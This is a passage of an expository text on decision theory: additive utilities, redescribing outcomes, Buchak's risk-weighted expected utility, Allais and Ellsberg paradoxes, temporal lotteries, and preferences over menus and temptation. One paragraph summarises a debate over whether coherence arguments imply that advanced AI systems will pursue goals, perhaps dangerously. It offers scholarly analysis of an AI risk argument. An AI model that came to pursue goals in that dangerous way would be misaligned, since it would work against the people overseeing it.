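
0.5(x + 1/42) − x = 1/84 − x/2.

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1/7, the value can be anything from 1/84 to −5/84. The bail example has the same range. If bail never leads to a rearrest that release would have avoided, x is 0 and the judge should impose bail. Rearrest data cannot determine x, because a judge cannot both release a defendant and impose bail on the same occasion.

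Koch and colleagues identify two axioms that remove this difficulty. The stronger one requires an agent to be indifferent between two lotteries if they involve the same decision for the same kind of person and give each result of that decision the same probability. The results other decisions would have had are then irrelevant, much as in ethical actualism. Adding this axiom to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms reduces the theory to ordinary utility, which depends only on the decision, its result, and the person's observed characteristics.

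The weaker axiom requires indifference only if the two lotteries also give the same probabilities to the results of every other decision. The agent may care about those results, but not about how they are correlated. Her utility function is then additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on the chosen decision and the result of one available decision:

u(d; y₀, …, yₖ₋₁) = u₀(d; y₀) + … + uₖ₋₁(d; yₖ₋₁), where k is the number of decisions.

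This utility function's expected value depends only on the separate probabilities for each decision, which a randomised trial can estimate. Koch and Imai had already proved that no other utility function of this kind has an expected value that such data can determine for every population.

For a choice between two decisions, an additive utility function always recommends the same choice as some ordinary one, so the larger space has no advantage. Suppose the value of each treatment is its own survival rate minus half the survival rate of the other. If the rates are p₀ and p₁, the second treatment is better by (p₁ − p₀/2) − (p₀ − p₁/2) = 1.5(p₁ − p₀), so the doctor chooses the one with the higher survival rate. A doctor with an additive utility function therefore cannot apply the asymmetric rule from the roulette example to two treatments on the basis of survival rates alone.

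With three or more decisions, additive utilities can also make the ranking of two treatments depend on the success rate of another, even if the doctor has none of it in stock. Suppose a drastic treatment always works but is worth using only if a mild treatment would have failed. Its value is the probability that the mild treatment fails. A third treatment works half the time, so its value is 1/2. If the mild treatment works 25% of the time, the drastic treatment has a value of 3/4 and is better than the third. If the mild treatment works 75% of the time, the drastic treatment has a value of only 1/4 and is worse than the third.

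The larger space grows exponentially with the number of decisions. With K decisions and M possible results for each, there are Mᴷ ways to assign results to decisions. The agent may make any of the K decisions in each case, so there are K × Mᴷ outcomes. An additive utility function needs far fewer numbers, because each decision requires only a baseline and M − 1 adjustments for each of the K results. The table leaves out differences between patients, which would multiply every entry.

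| Decisions (K) | Results (M) | Ordinary outcomes (K × M) | Outcomes with every result listed (K × Mᴷ) | Numbers in an additive utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 3,000 | 84 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 billion | 910 |

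## Keeping outcomes coarse and changing the decision rule

Describing outcomes by what every decision would have led to preserves the expected utility formula but makes the outcome space enormous. The opposite policy is to define the outcomes before looking at the agent's choices, and to change the formula if it does not fit those choices. Philosophers often redescribe outcomes instead, but Schwarz notes that this is very uncommon in other fields.

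### The case for fixed outcomes

The main argument for fixing outcomes is that a theory should be able to fail. If a theorist can relabel one of the zeros in Allais's lotteries after seeing what people choose, no choices could have counted against the axiom. The decision analyst Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that with this much flexibility "no longer is zero the same as zero". In 1975 the psychologist Amos Tversky added that without limits on how to interpret outcomes, the theory is empty both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it. Baccelli and Mongin, who quote both, compare redescription to dismissing a failed experiment by saying the conditions were wrong, an excuse that may be true but does not explain the result.

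Fixed outcomes also let a theorist use one choice to learn about another. Suppose £100 is the same outcome whether it comes from a bet on a coin or a bet on rain. An agent's choices about the coin then help to measure the utility of £100, which the theorist can use to infer from her choices about rain how probable she thinks rain is. If "£100 from the rain bet" is a separate outcome, no other act yields it, so no other choice reveals its utility. Constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state, are also easier to imagine when that outcome is £100 than when it is "£100 after running a risk", because an agent who is certain to get £100 runs no risk.

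None of this requires the theorist to ignore attitudes to risk or to call them irrational. They can go into the decision rule.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak explains preferences with three attitudes instead of two. Utilities measure how much the agent values each outcome, and probabilities measure how likely she thinks each state is. A risk function r measures how much she cares about what happens in an act's better states compared with its worse ones. It turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1.

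List an act's possible outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let Pⱼ be the probability of getting xⱼ or something later in the list. The act's risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts with the utility she is sure of getting, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the improvement's probability. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she is cautious, and an even chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of its value.

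This rule can explain both of Allais's choices while treating every zero alike. With r(p) = p² and the utilities used earlier, u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.5, the four options have these values:

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 0.5 = 0.9851
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.1² × 1.5 = 0.015

The agent therefore chooses A over B and D over C. Reducing the chance of winning at least 100 million from 100% to 99% lowers the weight she gives that chance by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, while reducing it from 11% to 10% lowers the weight by only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021. This difference fits Allais's own reasons for the choices.

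Buchak argues that each of the three attitudes corresponds to a recognisable feature of preference. The agent's bets show which events she thinks are more probable. Her trade-offs between acts that put the events in the same order, from worst to best, determine differences in utility. Her risk function shows up in how much she must gain in an act's other events to make up for a loss in its best event.

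The rule violates Savage's P2, which causes problems when decisions take place over time. The philosopher Rachael Briggs illustrates this with a case based on Allais's lotteries. Suppose that before choosing between A and B, the agent can find out whether the ball is one of the first 11, and that she gets a small bonus for doing so, worth 0.01 whatever happens. If the ball is one of the first 11, B gives her a 10/11 chance of 500 million. This is worth (10/11)² × 1.5, or about 1.24, compared with 1 for A, so she will choose B. If it isn't, A and B both pay 100 million. Accepting the information is therefore equivalent to choosing B with the bonus, which is worth 0.9951. Refusing it and choosing A is worth 1, so if she foresees her later choice, she turns down free information and a bonus.

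Briggs objects that the agent could have accepted the bonus and then chosen A, which would have been better than A alone in every state. Buchak replies that this depends on what counts as an option. If the agent can commit herself to a plan, she will take the bonus and stick to A. If she can only decide what to do now, "A with the bonus" is never available to her. She is then like two people who each choose sensibly but reach a result they both dislike. This answers the charge of irrationality, but an agent who can't commit herself still loses the bonus.

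Another objection, from Richard Pettigrew, is that the rule gives bad estimates. Consider two bets on a fair coin, one worth 100 units of utility if it lands heads and the other worth 100 if it lands tails. The cautious agent values each bet at 25, while expected utility gives 50. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 75² + 25² = 6,250 for the cautious agent and 50² + 50² = 5,000 for expected utility. Buchak answers that the value of an act is not a forecast of how it will turn out, and that someone who cares more about bad results will also care more about errors about them. She accepts that such an agent cannot be aiming at accuracy in Pettigrew's sense.

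### Why unrestricted redescription is empty

A simple proof supports the worry about redescription. Suppose an outcome may record the menu, the set of options from which the agent chooses.

1. For each menu S, let c(S) be the option the agent chooses, whatever her reasons.
2. Let (x, S) be the outcome "x, chosen from S". Give it utility 1 if x is c(S), and 0 otherwise.
3. When the agent faces S, only outcomes of the form (x, S) are available. Exactly one of them has utility 1, and she chooses it.

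This holds for every menu, so every pattern of choice maximises utility.

The economist Amartya Sen gave a well-known example of choices that seem to require including the menu in the outcome. A guest takes the medium slice of cake when offered a small, a medium and a large slice, but takes the small one when offered only the small and the medium. If the outcomes are just slices, her first choice requires u(medium) > u(small) and her second requires the reverse. Her choices also violate the contraction condition, under which an option chosen from a menu should still be chosen when other options are removed.

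The guest explains that taking the largest slice is rude. The method in the proof can represent her choices by assigning utility 1 to "medium, from three slices" and "small, from two slices". But the same method works for a guest who chooses on a whim, so the utilities do not show whether a guest is being polite.

In another of Sen's examples, someone would rather have tea at an acquaintance's house than stay at home. When the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home, because the larger menu gives her information about the acquaintance. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. The proof supports him, because choices from menus rule out nothing by themselves.

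The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* explains that probabilities become just as arbitrary if each outcome records the act that produced it. Suppose a bet on rain pays £100 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and the modeller wants the bet to have an expected utility of 1. If rain has a probability of 0.5, the modeller can give "£100 from this bet" a utility of 2 and "nothing from this bet" a utility of 0. If rain has a probability of 0.1, the modeller can raise the utility of the £100 to 10 instead. No other act has these outcomes, so no other preference can show which probability is right.

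A similar construction has caused a dispute in AI theory. Some writers inferred from results such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that highly capable AI systems would pursue goals, perhaps dangerously. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories, for instance one that gives 1 to whatever the system would do after each history and 0 to anything else. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, agrees that coherence is compatible with any history of behaviour. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also from AI Impacts, nevertheless defends the weaker claim that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards pursuing goals. Other critics, including some writing in 2026, reply that developers train AI systems to achieve results, and that such training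 would eliminate a preference for going round in circles. This is a good reason to expect goals, but it comes from facts about training, so Shah is still right that coherence alone predicts little.

### Rules for telling outcomes apart

Philosophers have proposed rules to limit redescription. Broome would treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Johan Gustafsson's variant treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. Under either rule, the modeller may distinguish taking the largest slice from taking the second-largest if it is rational to care about manners.

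Broome also offers an alternative, which Mamou calls the requirement of indifference. The modeller may describe outcomes as finely as she likes, but rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between two outcomes unless they differ in a way that justifies a preference.

Broome uses these rules against moderate Humeans, who hold that no preference is irrational by itself but that preferences can be irrational in combination. These Humeans cannot accept either rule, because both imply that reason forbids certain individual preferences. Without a rule, transitivity excludes no pattern of choice, so Broome concludes that a Humean must let people choose in any way. Mamou replies that decision theory presupposes a description that includes everything relevant to the agent. In his view, a Humean can criticise a description for misrepresenting what the agent cares about without criticising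 what she cares about.

Baccelli and Mongin think Broome's rule is ambiguous. It might require only that a preference for politeness make sense of the guest's choices, or it might require that politeness be worth caring about, which raises much larger questions about manners and their social purpose. They also agree with Dreier that the agent's actual reason matters, not a possible one.

Dreier would therefore distinguish outcomes only if the agent actually has a preference between them. Philip Pettit's proposal, which distinguishes them by the properties that the agent wants or dislikes, will usually give the same result. Baccelli and Mongin prefer Dreier's rule to Broome's, but find it hard to apply. We can easily ask a guest about manners, but it is much harder to find out whether someone distinguishes between two ways of winning nothing in Allais's urn, since she may regret a choice without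 describing its outcomes as the theorist does.

Mamou shows that it can be hard to know which preference to ask about. Maurice stayed at home instead of visiting Rome, but went mountaineering instead of staying at home because he was afraid of looking like a coward. Dreier would check whether he prefers "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. Mamou's Mauricette makes the same choices for different reasons. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but visiting Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She does not prefer staying at home to mountaineering, so she fails the test for Maurice, although her choices are just as reasonable. To choose the right test for her, the theorist would already have to know that her special case is "Rome instead of home".

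Schwarz rejects all such limits. Suppose someone pays £1 to swap a £10 note with an odd serial number for one with an even number, although reason requires her to be indifferent between them. Under Broome's rule the notes are the same outcome, so she has paid £1 for nothing and violated expected utility. Schwarz would criticise her desire for an even number rather than her choice. This description seems better, because a theory of how to act on one's desires must be able to represent foolish ones.

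Schwarz accepts that any behaviour can maximise expected utility, since someone's only goal could be to behave in exactly that way. The theory can still make predictions if we have independent evidence about the agent's goals. If the guest avoids the largest slice out of politeness, she should also avoid it when there are four slices. A utility function built separately for each menu implies nothing about her choice from a menu she has not yet faced.

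In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović argues that every attempt to limit how outcomes can be redescribed leaves the requirements of rationality either too permissive or unjustified. He would keep outcomes coarse and accept that requirements such as transitivity do not apply everywhere. This avoids inventing an outcome for every exception, but decision theorists then have to specify where each requirement applies.

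### Baccelli and Mongin's three complaints

Baccelli and Mongin think these rules miss the main problems. They call redescription trivial because it usually saves an axiom only by making it inapplicable to the puzzling choices. They would like the redescribed axiom to imply one of those choices, given the other. They also say redescriptions are often incomplete, like the one that mentioned regret only on ball 11. Finally, they find redescription isolated from the rest of decision theory, which already has detailed theories of norms, regret and disappointment. They propose judging each redescription by what happens when someone develops it with these theories.

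Baccelli and Mongin analyze Sen's guest using a theory by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura that specifies which options a social norm forbids in each menu. The contraction condition then applies only to permitted options. When only two slices are offered, the norm forbids the medium one, so the condition no longer requires the guest to take it. For the invitation to tea, Bossert treats "tea" as a set of two possible outcomes, tea in a house with cocaine and tea in a house without it. An offer of cocaine rules out the second, and the choices then fit a single ranking. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that both theories are complete and well connected to the rest of the field, but preserve the contraction condition only trivially.

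Their verdict on the guest is a little harsh. If four slices are numbered 1 to 4 from smallest to largest and she takes slice 3, the amended condition requires her to take slice 3 again when the host removes slice 1, because the norm still permits it. The condition does not apply to Sen's pair of menus, but it still rules out other choices, unlike a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever she takes.

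The redescription of Allais's choices does worse. Regret theories that compare options ball by ball satisfy P2 but cannot produce the choices, for the reason given earlier. Disappointment theories compare what the agent gets with what the same option could have given her on other balls. In a simplified version of David Bell's theory, the agent loses more utility the further her winnings fall below the option's average payoff. The averages are 139 million for B, 11 million for C and 50 million for D, so winning nothing is more disappointing after choosing B than after choosing D.

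An agent who judges options by their worst results would then choose C over D, not A and D as Baccelli and Mongin say, because winning nothing falls short of C's average by only 11 million. But an agent who averages over all the results can make both of Allais's choices. If disappointment lowers utility by 0.01 times the square root of the shortfall in millions, and the other utilities are as before, A is worth 1, B about 0.983, C about 0.080 and D about 0.086. These preferences violate P2 if the outcomes are amounts of money. So regret preserves P2 and disappointment reproduces Allais's choices, which is the dilemma mentioned earlier.

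Their most favourable verdict is on Daniel Ellsberg's paradox, in which people prefer bets with known chances. An urn contains one red ball and two others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The successful treatment keeps the outcomes as amounts of money but describes the states more finely, so that each specifies both the urn's contents and the ball drawn. It then uses a different rule, second-order expected utility. The agent calculates a bet's expected utility for each possible urn, applies a curved function to the results, and averages the transformed values.

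For example, let a win have utility 1 and a loss 0, let the curved function be the square root, and suppose that zero, one and two black balls are equally probable. Betting on red is then worth √(1/3), or about 0.58, and betting on black about 0.46. "Black or yellow" is worth about 0.82 and "red or yellow" about 0.80, so the rule yields both preferences. This supports keeping outcomes coarse, since the improvement came from describing the states more finely and changing the formula.

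### The Allais dilemma and independent lotteries

Whether the dilemma holds depends on which outcomes the axiom applies to. If winning nothing when the average payoff is 139 million is a different outcome from winning nothing when the average is 50 million, the disappointed agent maximises expected utility and satisfies P2. Baccelli and Mongin would call this redescription trivial, but it preserves the axiom and reproduces the choices.

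Koch and colleagues do something similar with regret, applying the axioms to outcomes that record both the agent's prize, x, and what the other option would have paid, y. The regret formula they took from Bell, x + 1 − e^(−λ(x − y)), can also be tested on Allais's lotteries. With λ = 5 and prizes worth 0, 1 and 1.5 as before, it gives these differences in expected utility:

| Comparison | One ball settles both options | Independent draws |
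|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| C minus D | 0.23 | −146 |

The agent chooses A and D, as Allais recommended, if the draws are independent, but A and C if one ball determines the outcome of both options. Baccelli and Mongin acknowledge in a note that an earlier regret theory, by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, can also produce Allais's choices if the draws are independent. Since the draws in Allais's original lotteries could be independent, their dilemma holds for regret only in the urn version.

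Koch and colleagues' approach also avoids two of the three complaints, because it counts regret for every possible result and includes established regret theory as a special case. It is still trivial in Baccelli and Mongin's sense, because the independence axiom no longer connects the two choices. Its utilities are also extreme. In this example, winning nothing when the other option would have paid 500 million has a utility of about −1,807, on a scale where 100 million has a utility of 1.

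Buchak's rule gives the same choices in both columns because it uses only the probabilities of each option's own outcomes. An experiment could therefore compare the two explanations by changing only whether one ball settles both options. If people stopped choosing D in the urn version, that would favour the regret explanation. If they still chose D, regret about the other option's payoff could not explain their choice.

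### Risk-weighting as expected utility

Schwarz says that if he wanted a theory that predicts behaviour, he would keep the expected utility formula and restrict the utility function. Pettigrew has shown how to do this for Buchak's theory. He assigns utilities to pairs of an outcome and an act, such as "500 million from B". To get a pair's utility, he multiplies the outcome's ordinary utility by the weight Buchak's rule gives that outcome, then divides by the outcome's probability. For example, getting exactly 100 million from B has a weight of 0.99² − 0.1² = 0.9701 and a probability of 0.89, so the ordinary utility of 100 million is multiplied by 1.09.

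| Result of B | Nothing | 100 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Weight in Buchak's rule | 0.0199 | 0.9701 | 0.01 |
| Weight divided by probability | 1.99 | 1.09 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary utility | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Utility of the pair | 0 | 1.09 | 0.15 |

The expected utility of these pairs is 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.9851, which is B's value under Buchak's rule. The method works for every act, so an agent who follows her rule also maximises expected utility in the larger space. The utility of each pair depends on the utility of getting the same outcome for certain, so the modeller cannot choose the utilities and probabilities freely.

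Buchak had doubted that any such restatement could be consistent. If two events give equally good results, the modeller can list either one first, and each result's multiplier seems to depend on the order. Pettigrew avoids this by grouping results of equal utility and giving each group one multiplier. Buchak accepts that this solves the consistency problem.

Buchak had also objected that utilities should belong to ends, while an act is only a means. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* answers with an example from Bernard Williams. Someone may reasonably think it worse to kill a prisoner herself than for a firing squad to kill him, so how an outcome comes about can matter to her. She can start from the badness of the death and adjust it for her own part in it. Similarly, an agent can start from the utility of £50 for certain and adjust it for the risk she took.

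Buchak's remaining objection is that the new utilities are hard to interpret. In the table, winning 500 million from B has a lower utility than winning 100 million from B. This ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Subtracting 1 from all the ordinary utilities leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but the utilities of the three pairs become −1.99, 0 and 0.05, so winning 500 million now has the highest utility. If there is a fact about which result the agent would rather have, Pettigrew's utilities cannot represent it. Buchak calls them "a muddle" of utility and attitude to risk.

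A different restatement avoids this problem. B's expected utility is 1.04 and its value under Buchak's rule is 0.9851, so the modeller can subtract the difference, 0.0549, from the utility of each of B's results. The results then have utilities of −0.0549, 0.9451 and 1.4451, with an expected value of 0.9851. Winning 500 million is still the best result, and rescaling the utilities does not change the order. This resembles the earlier treatment of a cautious gambler who loses the same amount of utility whether she wins or loses. But the modeller needs the risk function to calculate the deduction for each new act, so moving risk into the outcomes does not remove the third attitude Buchak added to the theory.

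## Outcomes and states built in layers

Pettigrew's utilities require a new calculation for every act, and outcomes that record the menu can fit any choices. Some economists instead enlarge the space by a fixed method. Before looking at anyone's choices, they decide that a prize may contain a further lottery, or that agents may rank whole menus, and then put axioms on the larger space. Agents can then have preferences that ordinary lotteries cannot express, but the axioms still rule some preferences out. How much they rule out varies a good deal between methods.

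### Prizes that contain lotteries

Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a traveller spends next summer in Cardiff or Amsterdam. She can toss the coin today or on the night before she leaves. Either way she has an even chance of each city, so the two arrangements are the same lottery in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, which therefore rules out a preference for finding out early.

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, distinguish lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves. Their objects, called temporal lotteries, have a definition that starts with the last period and works backwards:

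1. In the last period, a temporal lottery is an ordinary lottery over that period's payoffs.
2. In the period before, a prize is a payoff together with one of the lotteries from step 1. A temporal lottery is a lottery over such pairs.
3. Each earlier period repeats step 2, using the temporal lotteries of the period that follows it.

If the traveller tosses the coin today, she has an even chance of each of two prizes, "nothing now, then Cardiff for certain" and "nothing now, then Amsterdam for certain". If she waits, she is certain to get the prize "nothing now, then an even chance of each city". The two options are different objects, so she can prefer one to the other.

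The agent also values temporal lotteries backwards, starting from the last period. Let Cardiff be worth 1 and Amsterdam 0. In the last period she calculates an expected utility. In the period before, she applies an increasing function g to the value of what is still to come, and averages the results. If g(w) = w², tossing the coin today is worth 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.5, while waiting is worth 0.5² = 0.25, so she prefers to know early. If g is the square root, tossing today is worth 0.5 but waiting is worth about 0.71, so she prefers to know later. In general, a g that curves upwards implies a preference for early resolution, and one that curves downwards implies a preference for late resolution. When g is a straight line, timing doesn't matter and the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility.

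The axioms still restrict the agent's preferences. Independence applies to all lotteries that resolve on the same date, so someone who makes both of Allais's choices when every draw takes place today violates this theory as well as the original one. Her preferences must also be consistent over time. If she will prefer one lottery to another tomorrow, today she must prefer any payoff followed by the first lottery to the same payoff followed by the second.

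People may also want early news because it helps them plan. A traveller who knows she is going to Cardiff can book a cheaper train. Chew and Epstein (1989) note that timing therefore generally matters to someone who ranks uncertain incomes by what they will let her consume. If the payoffs are consumption itself, the modeller has already fixed what she consumes in each case, so a preference for the early toss shows that she values knowing early for its own sake. Kreps and Porteus (1979) extended the theory to strategies for decisions with several steps in *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*.

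An experimenter can measure g by matching probabilities. When g(w) = w², a 50% chance of Cardiff that resolves late is exactly as good as a 25% chance that resolves today. An agent with this g has a very strong taste for news, since she would give up half her chance of Cardiff to find out early. With g(w) = w^1.1, she would accept a 47% chance that resolves today instead of a 50% chance that resolves late. *Temporal Risk* reports two experiments on choices of this kind, with lotteries that pay out on a fixed future date and resolve either now or later.

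The backward definition starts from the last period, so it cannot be used when there isn't one. Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, extended the space to an infinite horizon. Roughly, the construction describes a prospect one period ahead, then two, then three, and so on, with each description agreeing with the one before. A complete sequence of these descriptions is one temporal lottery. Each temporal lottery consists of consumption today and a lottery whose prizes are temporal lotteries from the same space.

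In their best-known formula, the value V of a prospect depends on today's consumption c and on the uncertain value V′ of the prospect that follows:

V = [(1 − β)c^ρ + βm^ρ]^(1/ρ), where m = (E[V′^α])^(1/α).

Here E is the expected value and β is the weight the agent gives the future. ρ determines how willing she is to trade consumption between dates, and α determines how much she dislikes risk. The standard model sets ρ and α equal, so it cannot represent someone who strongly dislikes risk but doesn't mind an uneven income. When α is less than ρ, the agent prefers risk to be resolved early. Duffie and Epstein (1992) consider this an acceptable drawback. The modeller mainly gives up the assumption that the agent is indifferent to when risk resolves, and the model's relations between consumption and asset returns then match the data better.

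Epstein and Zin also fit a broad class of rules that violate independence into the same space. A modeller can therefore enlarge the outcomes and change the decision rule at the same time.

### Menus and future tastes

A diner choosing a restaurant for next month may want both salad and steak on the menu because she doesn't know which she will feel like eating. If outcomes are only meals, a ranking of outcomes can't express this preference, since she will eat only one dish. Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) therefore has agents rank menus.

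Someone who knew her future taste would value each menu by its best dish, so a menu of both dishes would be exactly as good as one of the two alone. If she strictly prefers having both to having either alone, she must be uncertain about her taste. Kreps proved that, under weak axioms, she ranks menus as if each menu x had the value

V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s),

where s ranges over possible future tastes and the maximum is over the dishes b in x. For example, suppose there are two tastes, one that gives salad 2 and steak 0, and another that gives salad 0 and steak 2. Either dish alone is then worth 2, and the menu of both is worth 4.

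The theorist infers the tastes and their number from the ranking of menus, much as Savage inferred probabilities from bets. The model does not assume either one.

Under one of Kreps's axioms, a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. Under another, if adding a dish to a menu has no value, adding it to a larger menu that contains the first has none either. Suppose the diner is indifferent between salad alone and a menu of salad and steak. Then none of the tastes she thinks she might have ranks steak above salad, so adding steak to a menu of salad and soup has no value. If she nevertheless prefers that menu with steak added, no set of possible tastes can represent her preferences, so the theory can fail even though it concerns preferences over menus.

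The tastes are far from unique, however. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, consider an agent who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. With three dishes, either of these sets of tastes produces that ranking:

| | Salad | Steak | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One favourite, others tied** | | | |
| Salad lover | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Steak lover | 1 | 2 | 1 |
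| Soup lover | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **No ties** | | | |
| Salad, then soup | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Steak, then salad | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Soup, then steak | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With the tied tastes, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6. With the untied tastes, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. The two sets of tastes rank the menus the same way but have no taste in common, so the ranking does not reveal what the diner thinks she might want.

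Dekel and colleagues solve this by adding lotteries to the menus. Suppose one menu offers either salad or a coin toss between steak and soup, and a second menu adds a coin toss between salad and steak. With the tied tastes, both menus are worth 5, because no taste strictly favours the added option. With the untied tastes, the first menu is worth 4.5 and the second is worth 5, because someone who ranks steak first and salad second would choose the added option. Whether the agent prefers the second menu therefore shows which set of tastes is wrong.

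Dekel and colleagues prove that the set of future tastes is essentially unique if each taste satisfies expected utility. If every taste also counts in favour of a menu, no representation has fewer tastes, even one that drops the expected utility requirement. The main condition is that the agent is indifferent to also being able to choose at random between the items on a menu. They call this a weak requirement, but it excludes the mother who would rather toss a coin than give the treat directly to Abbie or Ben, because she values being able to toss the coin.

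A corrigendum by Dekel, Lipman and colleagues showed that one of the paper's representation theorems needed a stronger independence axiom and another needed a stronger continuity axiom.

Even when the set of tastes is unique, the theorist cannot infer how probable the agent thinks each taste is. Savage's theory has the same problem when utility depends on the state. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski 2013) addresses it by letting choices between menus depend on objective states as well as subjective tastes.

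Ahn and Sarver use the agent's later choices from the menu. If she orders salad from a menu of salad and steak on three evenings out of four, and she foresaw this correctly, she assigned probability 3/4 to the tastes that favour salad. Her ranking of menus then determines how strong those tastes are. The method can also show that she completely overlooked a taste when she chose the menu. Like Koch and colleagues' randomised trials, it replaces some hypothetical comparisons with data.

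### Temptation

More options can also make an agent worse off. Someone who plans to eat salad may avoid a restaurant that also serves burgers, even if she is sure she would order the salad there. She eats the same meal either way, so a utility function over meals alone cannot represent her preference.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, represent it with two utility functions. The function u gives the value of each meal when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. A menu A has the value

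U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where both maxima are over the items in A. Suppose u(salad) = 5, u(burger) = 3, v(salad) = 0 and v(burger) = 1.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Burger only | 4 | 1 | 3 |

When the menu has both, she chooses the salad because its total of 5 is higher than the burger's 4. Resisting the burger lowers the menu's value by 1. If v(burger) were 3, the burger's total would be 6 and she would eat it, so the menu with both would be worth 6 − 3 = 3, the same as the menu with only the burger.

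Gul and Pesendorfer extend the usual axioms of ordering, continuity and independence to menus of lotteries, and add an axiom called Set Betweenness, which requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, their union is no better than A and no worse than B. Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when the formula represents them. Set Betweenness implies that any finite menu is exactly as good as some menu of at most two of its items. With 20 dishes there are 1,048,575 menus, but the agent's values for the 20 one-dish menus and 190 two-dish menus determine the rest.

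Set Betweenness excludes some ordinary forms of temptation. Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone who might crave something sweet or something salty, with equal probability. Resisting the craving lowers her utility by 1 if the snack she craves is available. Adding either snack to a menu with only a healthy one therefore lowers her expected utility by 0.5. Adding both lowers it by 1, so the union is worse than either of the smaller menus. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation may be random or cumulative, but rule this out to stay close to the standard theory. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that Set Betweenness is the wrong test of whether temptation explains an agent's behaviour.

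Without any such axiom, every complete and transitive ranking of menus of plain dishes has an additive representation. The values 5, 4 and 3 in the table equal 4, plus 1 if the menu includes salad, minus 1 if it includes a burger. This is a sum over future tastes in which one taste counts against the menu. The same method works for any three values. With n dishes there are 2ⁿ − 1 menus, and the modeller can use one term for each non-empty group of dishes, so there are always weights that fit.

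In *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, Gorno (2016) relaxed Kreps's two substantive axioms and obtained an additive representation. He concluded that the lotteries in Dekel and colleagues' theory add no restrictions on choices without lotteries. Ranking menus therefore does not by itself restrict choice. The restrictions come from axioms such as Set Betweenness, or from applying independence to menus of lotteries.

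Gul and Pesendorfer justify independence for menus by assuming that the agent doesn't care whether a lottery resolves before or after she chooses from the menu. The traveller who wants to toss the coin today does care, so a theory that covers both her and the diner needs a weaker axiom.

Gul and Pesendorfer also consider preferences over pairs of a menu and the item chosen from it. If the utilities of such pairs are unrestricted, every pattern of choice maximises some utility function, but Gul and Pesendorfer restrict them. One item tempts the agent away from another if she would rather eat the second when the first is unavailable than when it is available. If a burger tempts her away from salad, salad cannot tempt her away from a burger. Adding items to a menu can never make it better to choose the same item, and can make it worse only if one of the new items tempts her away from everything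 already on the menu. Sen's guest violates the first of these conditions, because she finds it better to take the medium slice when there is a large one on the plate. Manners would need different axioms, so this approach requires a theory of each motive.

An observer cannot tell from the values alone whether the diner resists temptation. Someone who expects to eat the burger half the time, without any struggle, would also value the menu of both at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4. In *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, Dekel and Lipman (2012) prove more generally that any ranking of menus that fits a version of Gul and Pesendorfer's model with uncertain temptation also fits a model in which the agent gives in to whichever temptation arises. The observer would have to see what she orders to tell the two explanations apart.

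### States that describe other people

In games, the states need layers too. Suppose two shopkeepers, Nadia and Omar, must each decide whether to open on a holiday, when demand may be high or low. Nadia's profit depends on whether Omar opens. His decision depends on how likely he thinks high demand is and on what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she believes. A state that records only demand leaves out Nadia's uncertainty about what Omar believes, both about demand and about her own beliefs.

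The modeller can build the missing parts one level at a time:

1. Begin with the facts about demand, Ω = {high, low}.
2. Add how probable the other player thinks high demand is.
3. Add the other player's probabilities for combinations of demand and one's own probability of high demand.
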